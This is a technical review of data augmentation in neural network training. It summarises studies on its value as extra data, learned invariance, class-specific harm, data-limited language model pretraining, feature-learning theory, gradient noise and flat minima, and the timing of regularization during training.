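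| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No finite value |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops | About 4 | About 7.6 | No finite value |

The two largest values are rough because they lie at or beyond the edge of the measured range. The fitted curves put TrivialAug at about 3 on CINIC-10, not 4.

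"No finite value" means that accuracy with augmentation was above the ceiling b of the reference curve, so no number of extra CINIC-10 images would match it. Training on blurred images makes a network worse at classifying sharp ones, but gives it practice with blur that sharp photographs cannot provide. In such cases, the effect of augmentation can't be measured as a number of extra ordinary images, because augmentation supplies a different kind of data.

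### Which copies help

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, looked for properties that would predict which augmentations work. They tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, and measured two things for each:

- **Affinity** is the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images when it classifies augmented validation images, minus its accuracy on the ordinary ones. It is zero if the augmentation does not confuse the network and negative if it does.
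- **Diversity** is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. More varied copies are harder to fit, so the loss is higher.

Neither measure alone predicted test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, rotating half of the images by 45 degrees and cutout, which blanks out a square, each had an affinity below −15 points, yet both raised test accuracy more than 2 points above the 89.7% baseline. High diversity does not guarantee higher accuracy either, because an augmentation that erased the images completely would also have a high training loss.

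Affinity and diversity predicted accuracy much better together than separately. Among augmentations with similar affinity, those with higher diversity generally gave better accuracy, and among those with similar diversity, higher affinity generally did. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also rotated images by 60 degrees, varying the probability of rotation from 10% to 90%. As the probability rose, affinity fell steadily, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability.

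Measuring diversity has limited use for choosing augmentations, because it takes a full training run with each one, and after that run one could measure the test accuracy instead.

Their more informative experiment held the number of different images constant by applying each augmentation once to the whole training set and then training on the altered set. Almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than no augmentation. Only some crops showed a gain, and it was smaller than the standard error. Drawing a new random copy each time an image was used always worked better than augmenting it once.

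Geiping and colleagues found the same pattern for TrivialAug with flips and crops. Replacing every image with one fixed altered copy reduced the value of the dataset to 0.70 times the original. Two copies per image raised it to 1.31 times, four to 1.98 and sixteen to 3.71.

These results support the extra-data explanation, since altered images are no better than the originals and help only by adding variety. They also show that most of the gain does not require fresh randomness at every step. But the extra-data explanation does not account for why a network would learn anything useful from photographs with a blank square in them.

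### Invariance without augmentation

If flips help only by making a network ignore left-right orientation, then a network that ignores it by design should do just as well without them. Geiping and colleagues built three such networks from a ResNet-18, all with the same number of parameters:

- One averages its predictions for the image and its mirror image, in training as well as in testing.
- Another uses a fixed rule to choose one of the two versions and processes only that one.
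- The last constrains its convolutional filters so that mirroring the input cannot change the output.

Networks with built-in flip invariance outperformed an ordinary network trained without flips. But on small and medium-sized training sets, an ordinary network trained with random flips did better still, and the invariant networks caught up only as the dataset grew. Invariance therefore explains only part of the gain from augmentation when data are scarce, which is when augmentation is most useful.

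They attribute the remainder to gradient noise and flatter minima. Another possible reason is that augmentation imposes a stricter requirement than invariance. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 99% on a photograph of an animal and 41% on its mirror image. Averaging the two probabilities gives 70% and a loss of 0.36. Training on the two copies separately gives losses of 0.01 and 0.89, which average 0.45. The difference acts like the variance penalty in the kernel theory and pushes the network to recognize the animal in both orientations. In the other two designs, both copies always get the same prediction, so this penalty is zero. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of gradient noise.

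In another test, Geiping and colleagues used augmentations unrelated to the symmetry of the task. They took one image from each CIFAR-10 class and made a new dataset from rotated versions of those ten images. The network had to identify which original each rotated image came from. No rotation can turn an image into its mirror image or a crop, so flips and crops produced images that could never appear in the test set.

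Both augmentations still helped, and crops, which create many more different images, helped a great deal. Neither the extra-data explanation nor the invariance explanation accounts for this in its simple form, because the copies are not samples of the test data and the test never requires the invariance. The invariance may still help indirectly, since rotation moves most parts of an image to a new place and crops might make a network less sensitive to position in general.

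### Classes that lose accuracy

An invariance can also be wrong for some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength, using 20 runs per setting. The strongest setting allowed crops that kept as little as 8% of the image. Average accuracy rose with stronger crops, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

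Their explanation is that a crop can preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. Pretrained networks could still recognize some classes from 8% of the image, while accuracy on others began to fall once about half the image was missing. Since every crop keeps the original training label, a network that fits all the crops must learn some wrong associations.

The harm from data augmentation can carry over to other tasks. In one experiment, networks pretrained on ImageNet were frozen, and only a new final layer was trained on iNaturalist, a dataset of 10,000 classes. Using random crops during pretraining lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

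Weight decay also harmed some classes, although it uses no knowledge about images. Balestriero and colleagues tested, for each class, the hypothesis that the regularizer had improved accuracy. At 95% confidence, they rejected it for 4.5% of classes with random crops and 30.3% with weight decay. Mistaken invariances therefore cannot explain all the harm that regularizers do to individual classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding of class-specific harm to augmentations that blend several images into one.

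Part of the problem lies in the labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the analysis with newer annotations, which allow several correct labels per image. The 50 worst-affected classes lost an average of 5 points of accuracy on the original labels but 1 point on the new ones. For "barn spider", the strongest crops gave the highest accuracy on the new labels.

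They also looked at the network's confusions among the worst-affected classes. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between objects that often appear together. Another 16% involved practically identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% involved unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Many of these confusions arise because strong crops make one class look like another. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel but still has the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. This would explain why an earlier remedy failed, in which Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that lost accuracy. In this example, the remedy would leave wheel images uncropped, but the misleading crops come from car images.

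Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for the classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly more often. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 |
| Mild crops for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 |
| No crops for the harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 |
| Weaker crops for the 50 classes predicted wrongly more often | 76.68 | 56.34 |

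The new policy lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points and recovered nearly half of the accuracy difference between strong and mild crops on the harmed classes. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) also reports a training method, tested on five datasets, that reduces how much augmentation widens the range of accuracy across classes.

As in the car and wheel example, augmented copies of one class can change what the network predicts for another, so their value depends on the rest of the dataset. This doesn't fit the idea that augmentation simply gives each class more data of its own.

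### Augmentation compared with weight decay and dropout

A model trained on more data needs less regularization, so if augmentation acts as extra data, it might make other regularizers unnecessary. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, tested this with three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained each network with and without its original weight decay and dropout, and with three levels of augmentation.

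Weight decay and dropout together improved accuracy by 3.0% on average over a network with no regularization or augmentation, excluding one network that did worse with them on ImageNet. Light augmentation alone (flips and small shifts) improved accuracy by 8.5%, and combining it with weight decay and dropout improved accuracy by 7.9%. These networks had set records using all three methods, but removing weight decay and dropout raised accuracy in 4 of the 8 cases.

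The advantage of augmentation alone grew when Hernández-García and König changed the amount of training data or the depth of the network. With only 10% of the training images, networks trained with light augmentation alone kept 68% of their full-data accuracy, compared with 61% for those that also used weight decay and dropout. Adding or removing three layers of one architecture sharply lowered accuracy with weight decay and dropout but made little difference without them. They conclude that the right augmentation depends mainly on the type of data, while the right amount of weight decay or dropout depends on the network and the size of the dataset.

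The design of these experiments makes it hard to draw conclusions about weight decay itself. Weight decay was always added or removed together with dropout, so either one could have caused the losses. The original settings were also kept when the dataset or architecture changed. If the number of epochs stayed the same, training on 10% of the data meant 10% of the steps, so weight decay with a λ tuned for the full dataset may have had too few steps to take effect.

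The fixed settings may also have disadvantaged the unregularized networks. Their earlier paper, *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018), notes that the original learning rate is unlikely to be optimal once weight decay and dropout are removed. They had found a higher rate worked better for networks without regularization or augmentation. That result fits the step-size account of weight decay.

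Other experiments show that weight decay can still help on top of augmentation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, for example, found that it added about 2 points to a normalized ResNet32 already trained with augmentation. Extra data does not control the size of the steps in an overparameterized network, so there is no reason to expect augmentation to replace weight decay in that role.

### Augmentation when text runs out

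Augmentation should help most when real data are scarce, and language models now provide a way to test this. As developers run short of new text, they increasingly train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how many fresh tokens each repeated token is worth. If training on one billion tokens twice gives the same loss as training on 1.9 billion fresh tokens once, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

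The second pass through a text was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh text, almost as good as new data, in models with 23 to 361 million parameters. After that the value fell. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average after about

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, where the count of training tokens includes repeats. This is four to five passes for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. None of these runs used weight decay or dropout, which could change the numbers.

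They then augmented the repeats with BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how the same text splits into tokens. For a 45-million-parameter model, the effect depended on how many times the model saw the text. Augmentation raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte over one pass and by 0.010 over four, but lowered it by 0.022 over eight and by 0.154 over sixteen.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, went much further into the regime of scarce data. They trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual recommendation. They always measured loss on ordinary left-to-right text, whatever the augmentation during training:

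| Augmentation during training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a mask | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half of the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict one of the next five tokens, all equally likely | 4.016 | 32 |
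| Predict one of the next five tokens, usually the first | 3.870 | 60 |
| 5% random tokens, reversal and mostly-next prediction | 3.805 | 68 |

Without augmentation, the loss started rising again after epoch 16. Most augmentations lowered the minimum loss and delayed this rise. Moving the middle of a passage to the end lowered the minimum slightly, but the model then overfitted so quickly that by epoch 40 its loss was higher than without augmentation.

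Chen and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps when the training task stays close to the test task. Augmentations could also interfere when combined. Replacing 15% of the tokens and predicting mostly the next token each worked well alone, but together they gave 3.995, barely better than no augmentation. The ranking of augmentations largely held after the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training. On five benchmarks, the augmented models they tested scored 0.2 to 2.3 points above the baseline average of 41.0%, though individual scores at this size are noisy.

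Reversal is the hardest of these results to explain as extra data or learned invariance. Reversed passages are not additional English, and the test never contains any. The model also doesn't learn to ignore the direction of the text, because a special token at the start of each passage indicates the direction and the correct prediction depends on it. Reversal gives the same weights a second task on the same text. Memorizing which word comes next probably helps little in predicting which word came before, so the model may have to rely more on what the two tasks share.

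## Data augmentation, gradient noise and the order in which features are learned

Some benefits of augmentation, such as the gains from blanking out part of a photograph, are hard to explain as the result of extra data or learned invariance. Two other explanations concern training dynamics. One is that augmentation changes the order in which a network learns patterns, so that it learns useful ones before it memorizes the examples that contain them. The other is that choosing augmented copies at random adds gradient noise, which steers training towards flatter minima.

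### A race between learning and memorizing

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, describe augmentation as a way of making some features easier to learn and others harder. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network can use to predict the label. In their example, a network learns to detect cows. If most cows in the training photographs face right, the network may learn what right-facing cows look like and memorize the few that face left. If most stand on grass, it may learn to detect grass. Mirroring the photographs makes left-facing cows common, and blurring them makes the texture of grass harder to detect.

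They proved a version of this for a small network and artificial data. Each example is a set of patches, each a vector with d entries. One patch holds one of K true features, a vector of length 1 whose sign gives the label. Another holds random noise of length about s, which is different in every example. The network can therefore fit an example by learning its feature or by memorizing its noise.

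Each channel of the network takes the inner product of its weights with every patch and passes the result through an activation function that behaves like zᵠ for small z, with q at least 3. Let g be the inner product of a channel's weights with a feature that occurs in a fraction ρ of the n training examples. Early in training, with very small steps, g grows as

dg/dt ≈ ½ ρ g^(q−1)

Let h be the inner product with the noise in one particular example. It grows as

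dh/dt ≈ ½ (s²/n) h^(q−1)

Every example that contains the feature pushes g upward, which gives the factor ρ. Only one example in n pushes h upward, but it pushes harder because the noise vector is longer. For the same reason, h starts out about s times as large as g. Solving the two equations shows that g becomes large enough to classify with after a time proportional to 1/ρ, and h after a time proportional to n/s^q. The network therefore learns the feature before it memorizes the noise if

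nρ > s^q

The left-hand side is the number of examples that contain the feature.

Suppose 980 of 1,000 training images show an animal facing right and 20 show one facing left, with s = 4 and q = 3, so s^q = 64. In units where a feature present in every example takes time 1 to learn, the network learns the right-facing feature at time 1.02 and could memorize noise at about time 16. It would need until time 50 to learn the left-facing feature, but by then it has already fitted the 20 left-facing images through their noise. Their loss is close to zero, so they produce too little gradient to teach the network the left-facing feature.

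When the mirror image of every example is added, half of the 2,000 images face each way, so the network learns both features at time 2, long before it could memorize noise at time 31. Without mirroring, the dataset would need more than 3,200 images in the original proportions for the left-facing feature to exceed the threshold of 64 examples.

Shen and colleagues prove a precise version of this for networks at the moment when each first fits all its training examples with a clear margin. Without augmentation, the network has not learned any of the rare features by then, and it misclassifies about half of the test examples that contain them. If half of the examples contain rare features, the test error is at least about 25%. With augmentation that makes all features equally common, the test error is close to zero.

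The activation function makes each quantity's growth depend on a power of its current size, so larger quantities pull further ahead. A simple linear predictor, built by averaging the labelled patches, learns any feature whose frequency is above s²/√(nd). With 1,000 examples, s = 4 and d = 10 million, that threshold is 0.016%, so the predictor would learn the left-facing feature without augmentation. Augmentation therefore helps in more situations for nonlinear networks than for linear ones.

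#### What the model assumes

The proofs require d to be much larger than n², so that the noise vectors of different examples hardly overlap. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion, while a whole image has only 3,072 values. Shen and colleagues think it would be enough for d to be much larger than n, but CIFAR-10 does not meet that condition either.

The theorems also assume full gradient descent instead of SGD, a network with very few channels, and an augmentation that swaps the true features exactly. They don't rule out that a network trained for longer would learn the rare features, although its gradients would be small by then.

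The model still helps separate the landscape account from the dynamics account. Augmentation changes the objective here but doesn't exclude memorization. Each mirrored copy has its own noise vector, so a network could fit all the copies through their noise, as it could the originals. With or without augmentation, some perfect fits generalize well and others don't, and the order in which the network learns features determines which kind training reaches. Random sampling plays no part in this, since the network sees every copy at every step.

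### Tests with a misleading feature

To test the idea on photographs, Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They added a row of random pixels to some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. The test images had no such row, so a network that relied on its position to tell the classes apart would do badly.

They compared three ways of training:

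- **No augmentation.** The network saw the central 28 × 28 pixels of each 32 × 32 image.
- **Random crops.** The network saw a random 28 × 28 square, which shifts both the animal and the added row.
- **Shifting the row only.** In each epoch, the added row moved up or down by up to two pixels, while the rest of the image stayed as it was without augmentation.

Shifting only the row improved test accuracy, even when the row always stayed in the upper half of the image for cats and the lower half for dogs. No object moved, so invariance to object position does not easily explain the improvement. The row still predicted the class as reliably as before, but it now appeared in five places, about a fifth of the time in each. In the model, a pattern that occurs less often gets a smaller share of the gradient, so the network learns it more slowly. Random crops could raise accuracy further, perhaps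 because they also shift the useful features.

The experiment measured only final accuracy, not when the network learned the row or the animals, so it supports the account without directly showing the order of learning. Averaging the loss over five positions also changes the objective, and a network that depends on the exact position of the row would do worse on the new objective.

Another of their experiments varied the balance of features directly. Each artificial input had 15 pixels, one carrying the label and the rest noise. They trained a small convolutional network on a balanced set, in which the informative pixel appeared equally often in every position. They then added examples in which it was always the third pixel. Unless the noise was very large, the bigger dataset gave the same or lower test accuracy. The added examples were correctly labelled, so they should not have hurt if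 only the amount of data mattered.

Shen and colleagues also tested how much a single altered copy of an image helps. They kept the training set at 50,000 images but replaced up to half of the real CIFAR-10 images with altered copies of the remaining ones, using one fixed copy per image. Accuracy was nearly as high as with 50,000 real images. One copy per image is probably too few to teach the network an invariance, and Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing a cat's ear moved by two pixels helps almost as much as seeing a different ear. But the result fits the extra-data explanation equally well.

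### Why hiding part of an image can help

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the feature-learning approach to augmentations that remove or mix parts of images. In its model, each class has two features, such as an airplane's nose and tail, and either one is enough to recognize the class. Most images show both features, and a small fraction clearly show only one.

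One proof shows that when each class has two features, a three-layer convolutional network trained without augmentation learns only one of them. Which one it learns depends on the random starting weights. Once it has learned that feature, the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, so the remaining gradient is too small for it to learn the other. It correctly classifies test images that show both features but misclassifies about half of those that show only one.

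Crops, colour changes and cutout can all remove a feature from an image. If a blank square covers an airplane's nose, for example, the network can recognize the airplane only by its tail. When this happens often enough, the network learns both features and correctly classifies test images that show only one of them. This may explain why training on photographs with blank squares helps. The altered image doesn't need to look realistic, as long as it still contains a feature that the network has neglected.

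The effect depends more on the objective here than in the cow example. A network that has learned to recognize only noses can't classify an image of an airplane without a visible nose, except by memorizing it, so the augmented loss penalizes relying on that one feature.

Their other mechanism is mixing. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, which weakens the true features and adds features from another class. To fit the blended images, the network has to learn its features more strongly. The theorem gives this factor as at least

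0.6 / (0.6 − C₂ − C₃)

where C₂ is how much mixing weakens the true features and C₃ is how much it strengthens the misleading ones. If both are 0.2, the network's response to the true features is at least three times as strong.

Li, Pan and colleagues also trained two standard networks, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. These are their test accuracies, in percent:

| Augmentation | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet |
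|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.69 | 73.75 | 50.65 | 62.28 |
| Colour changes | 64.20 | 74.34 | 51.12 | 62.92 |
| Cutout | 66.86 | 77.60 | 54.56 | 64.63 |
| Random crops | 69.27 | 77.83 | 56.22 | 65.32 |
| Mixup | 67.41 | 75.55 | 54.93 | 64.93 |
| Random crops and Mixup | 71.39 | 79.59 | 58.92 | 68.05 |

Combining removal and mixing worked best in every column, as the theory predicts. But an account based on variety would predict the same, and these experiments did not measure which features the networks learned. The result for Mixup alone fits the theory poorly. According to the theorem, mixing improves accuracy only on test images noisier than the training images and makes no difference on ordinary ones, but in the table Mixup added between 1.8 and 4.3 points on the ordinary test sets.

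### Augmentation that fades away during training

In linear regression the features are fixed, so augmentation can't change which ones a model learns, but it can still affect where training ends. Hanin and Sun (2020), in *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression*, studied training in which the learning rate and the strength of the augmentation both change over time.

In linear regression with fewer examples than input dimensions, gradient descent without augmentation never changes the part of the weights that is orthogonal to every training input. Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the inputs acts as an L2 penalty and shrinks this part. If the loss is the mean squared error, each step with learning rate η multiplies it by about 1 − 2ησ².

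A constant amount of noise would remove the leftover part but would also prevent a perfect fit. Hanin and Sun proved that training can avoid both problems if the learning rate ηₜ and the noise variance σₜ² fall to zero at suitable speeds. The weights then converge to the perfect fit with the smallest norm, whatever their starting values, if

- **the sum of ηₜσₜ² over all steps is infinite**, so that the shrinkage continues until nothing is left, and
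- **the sum of ηₜ²σₜ² is finite**, so that the random errors from the noise do not add up without limit.

For example, suppose ηₜ falls as t^(−0.6) and σₜ² as t^(−0.3). The sum of t^(−0.9) is infinite and the sum of t^(−1.5) is finite, so training reaches the smallest-norm solution. If σₜ² instead falls as t^(−0.6), the sum of t^(−1.2) is finite, so the noise fades too quickly and some of the leftover part typically remains however long training lasts.

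The general theorem covers other augmentations, including random crops and Mixup. It also requires the minimum of the augmented loss to move slowly enough for training to keep up.

Here the training path affects the solution even though the problem is convex. By the end of training the augmentation has vanished, leaving the same objective as in ordinary regression. That objective has many minima, and the earlier noise moves the weights towards a different one from the one reached without augmentation. The theory covers where training converges but not how well the solution generalizes.

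In this theory, augmentation helps only through its average effect, which is the penalty. The random variation between augmented copies is a nuisance that the schedule has to keep under control. In a deep network, however, this noise might also help by steering training towards a better minimum.

### Suppressing the noise but keeping the average effect

According to *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025), many researchers have reported that gradient noise leads SGD to flatter minima. Random augmentation adds more noise, because the gradient also depends on the random transformation applied to each image.

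Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, separated the average effect of augmentation from this added noise. They drew several augmented copies of each image in the mini-batch and averaged their losses. They call the number of copies the augmentation multiplicity. Using 16 copies instead of one leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the variance from the choice of copy 16 times smaller.

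In their first experiments, the number of different images per batch stayed the same, so that only the noise from augmentation changed. They used networks without batch normalization, whose results depend on which examples share a batch. For each number of copies they tuned both the learning rate and the number of epochs. These are the best test accuracies, in percent:

| Training | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | NF-ResNet-50, ImageNet |
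|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 61.4 | – |
| One copy per image | 74.1 (256 epochs) | 77.9 (512 epochs) |
| Several copies per image | 74.3 (16 copies, 128 epochs) | 78.4 (8 copies, 128 epochs) |

On CIFAR-100, augmentation raised accuracy by almost 13 points, and suppressing its noise added another 0.2 points. Fort and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from augmentation's average effect and that the noise does harm. The harm is small in these runs, but the result is strong evidence against the noise causing the benefit. If it did, removing most of the noise should have sharply reduced accuracy.

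Using more copies of each image also requires more computation. On CIFAR-100, 16 copies for 128 epochs took eight times as many gradient calculations as one copy for 256 epochs. A second comparison therefore kept the batch size fixed, so that more copies meant fewer different images. At a batch size of 1,024 on CIFAR-100, four copies of each of 256 images gave 73.7% accuracy and one copy of each of 1,024 images gave 72.1%, with no increase in steps. In smaller batches, more copies still helped but typically needed more steps.

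#### Two kinds of gradient noise

At a fixed batch size, drawing more copies *increases* the total gradient noise, so less noise overall can't explain the gain. Let V be the variance from the choice of images and A the variance from the choice of copies. A batch of B inputs that contains m copies of each of B/m images has a gradient variance of

(mV + A) / B

The effect of noise on training also grows with the learning rate. If we multiply by η, we get

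(ηm/B) × (V + A/m)

Two runs with the same ηm and B therefore have the same noise from the choice of images, but the run with more copies has less noise from augmentation. Fort and colleagues compared such runs. The number of copies made little difference to accuracy when ηm was small. When ηm was large, runs with more copies remained stable and reached higher accuracy, while runs with one copy got worse.

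They infer that noise from the choice of images improves generalization and grows with the learning rate, but that noise from augmentation makes training unstable at high learning rates. This instability limits how much of the useful noise a run can have.

However, with 512 epochs on CIFAR-100, far more than the best number for runs with many copies, one copy per image gave higher accuracy than many copies at the same ηm. Noise from augmentation can therefore reduce overfitting in networks that train for too long.

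### Noise late in training and flatter minima

Geiping and colleagues reached a more favourable view of the noise in their study of how many real images an augmentation is worth. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and, every 10 epochs, measured how much the gradient varied between random mini-batches. Early in training, the gradients were noisier without augmentation. That noise soon vanished as the network fitted its training images, whereas random augmentation kept the noise high until late in training. This is probably because new augmented copies remain harder to fit, so the loss and its gradients stay larger, much as they do with weight decay.

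They also measured how far they could move the trained weights in a random direction before the loss on the original images reached 1.0. A larger distance means a flatter minimum. They compared four ways of drawing the copies, which keep the augmentation but change how much randomness it adds:

| Copies | Flips and crops: noise | Flips and crops: flatness | TrivialAug, flips and crops: noise | TrivialAug, flips and crops: flatness |
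|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| A new random copy each time | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| Several random copies in the same batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Four fixed copies, drawn at random | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Four fixed copies, all in the same batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

Minima were flatter when there was more noise at the end of training. Networks that saw the same four copies of each image in every batch ended in slightly sharper minima than networks trained without augmentation. So in these experiments, the extra flatness came mainly from the randomness of the copies.

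This pattern did not appear in every network. For a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-100, random flips and crops barely changed the noise (46.37 with augmentation, 46.39 without) or the flatness (7.79 with, 7.78 without).

The link from flatness to accuracy is weaker still. Training on four fixed copies of each image, made with flips and crops, gave a sharper minimum than training without augmentation, yet on the similar CINIC-10 dataset it helped as much as almost tripling the real data. In another test, TrivialAug produced flat minima at every dataset size, whether or not it was worth many extra images. Geiping and colleagues suggest that TrivialAug may make networks "artificially" flat.

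### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies seem to disagree about whether noise from augmentation is useful, but they measured different things:

| | Fort and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Tuned for each number of copies | Same schedule for all runs, with a peak of 0.1 |
| Length of training | Tuned for each number of copies | 60,000 steps |
| Outcome | Test accuracy | Gradient noise and flatness |

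Their measurements are compatible, and Geiping and colleagues also found that putting several augmented copies of an example in the same batch reduces gradient noise. Random augmentation can raise this noise late in training and lead to a flatter minimum, yet the noise can still slightly reduce accuracy when the learning rate is tuned for each method. A fixed learning rate would hide this reduction, because the advantage of several copies appeared mainly at high learning rates.

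The exception for long training suggests that the noise may also have a benefit. Geiping and colleagues found that augmentation keeps gradients noisy even after an overtrained network has closely fitted its training images. This noise may well slow overfitting. With a well-chosen number of epochs there is less overfitting to prevent, and the noise mostly makes large steps harder to take.

We can't reconcile Fort and colleagues' results with the suggestion by Geiping and colleagues that the added noise explains why random flips beat built-in flip invariance. Geiping and colleagues base this on measurements of noise and flatness. Fort and colleagues tested it more directly by changing the noise and measuring test accuracy. Their results also agree with the earlier full-batch experiments on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on ten fixed copies of each image generalized almost as well as one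 trained by SGD. A comparison that tuned the learning rate separately for each row of the table of copies, and reported both test accuracy and flatness, would be more conclusive.

### Flatness without noise

Augmentation could also flatten the minimum by changing the objective. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that a small change in the weights often has the same effect on the output as a small change in the input. For example, in the model f(x) = wx with w = 2 and x = 1, raising either w by 0.1 or x by 0.05 changes the output from 2 to 2.1. If training has made the loss low for every input within 0.05 of x, then the loss at x must also be low for every weight within 0.1 of w.

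Their theorems extend this to nonlinear networks. If an augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original, and the network fits all of those copies perfectly, then the loss is also low in a region around its weights, even without gradient noise. The size of the region depends on how sensitive the output is to changes in the inputs relative to changes in the weights.

The conditions exclude some of the most common augmentations. Flipping an image, for example, produces a single copy, usually far from the original, and does not fill the space around it. The theorem on flatness also compares only the sharpest perfect fits with and without augmentation, so it doesn't show that training will reach a flatter fit.

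To test the theory, Yoo and Yoon trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five advanced augmentations. They measured how often each produced an image close to the original, then computed three measures of flatness. The three methods that sometimes produced close copies (AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix) led to flatter minima on every measure. DeepAugment and StyleAug, which almost never produced close copies, gave mixed results. On CIFAR-100, DeepAugment had the flattest minimum by one measure, was about level with no augmentation by another, and was clearly sharper by the third.

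The runs used random copies, so they can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the noise. Geiping and colleagues came closer to doing so with four fixed copies in every batch, and they found a minimum no flatter than without augmentation. But four copies are far too few to fill the space around an image, so that result does not refute the theorem.

Yoo and Yoon also tested robustness to corrupted images, adversarial attacks and changes of image style, but not accuracy on ordinary test images. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the error was 59.1% without augmentation, 42.6% with AugMix and 35.1% with PixMix. They argue that augmentations give larger gains when they produce more copies close to the original. But PixMix had a lower error than AugMix even though only about 0.1% of its images were within a distance of 0.5 from the original, compared with about 10% for AugMix.

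## Switching regularization on and off during training

In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues tested the landscape and dynamics accounts by applying weight decay or data augmentation for only part of training. Their results became the best-known evidence for the dynamics account.

### The original experiments

They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using SGD with momentum 0.9. For ResNet-18, η started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, and λ was 0.0005. When they varied the timing of weight decay, they kept augmentation (random crops and flips) on throughout, and the other way round. They tried three kinds of schedule:

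- **Removal.** The regularizer is on from the start and goes off at epoch t.
- **Delay.** The regularizer is off at first and comes on at epoch t.
- **Window.** The regularizer is on for only 50 epochs, starting at epoch t.

Networks whose regularizer came on late trained for 50 extra epochs so that they could converge.

Removing weight decay or data augmentation after about epoch 100 made no measurable difference to test accuracy. The training loss fell to nearly zero regardless of when the regularizer was removed, and ResNet-18 still reached a test error of about 5%, the same as with weight decay throughout training. For All-CNN, removing weight decay at epoch 75 improved accuracy.

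Delaying weight decay until epoch 50 raised ResNet-18's final test error from 5% to about 7%, and starting it even later didn't help either. By the end of training, the networks with and without the delay were minimizing the same penalized objective, so this result counts against the explanation that weight decay helps by changing the loss landscape.

The window experiments showed the same pattern. Compared with no weight decay, a window of decay starting at epoch 0 raised test accuracy by 1.92 points, almost as much as decay throughout training. A window starting at epoch 25 raised it by 1.39 points, and one starting at epoch 50 by only 0.24. Golatkar and colleagues call the early part of training a critical period, by analogy with animals, in which a temporary deficit early in life can cause permanent harm.

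Augmentation's benefit depended much less on timing than weight decay's did. Applying augmentation for 50 epochs helped about equally at any point in training, and starting it late did less harm than starting weight decay late.

The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and with a learning rate that fell tenfold every 60 epochs. They were also similar without batch normalization, except that the timing of augmentation mattered more, and the middle epochs mattered most. Because weight decay still helped those networks most early in training, Golatkar and colleagues argue that its effect on scale-invariant weights cannot fully explain why it helps.

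### What changed inside the networks

The advantage might last only because the weights can no longer move, so Golatkar and colleagues checked whether they moved after the switch. The weight norm changed considerably when weight decay stopped at epoch 75 or 100. They also projected the training paths onto two dimensions. Networks whose weight decay stopped by epoch 50 ended in different regions of weight space, while those whose decay stopped later ended at different points within the same region. They conclude that regularization steers early training towards a region with many good solutions, and that it matters little which of them the network then reaches.

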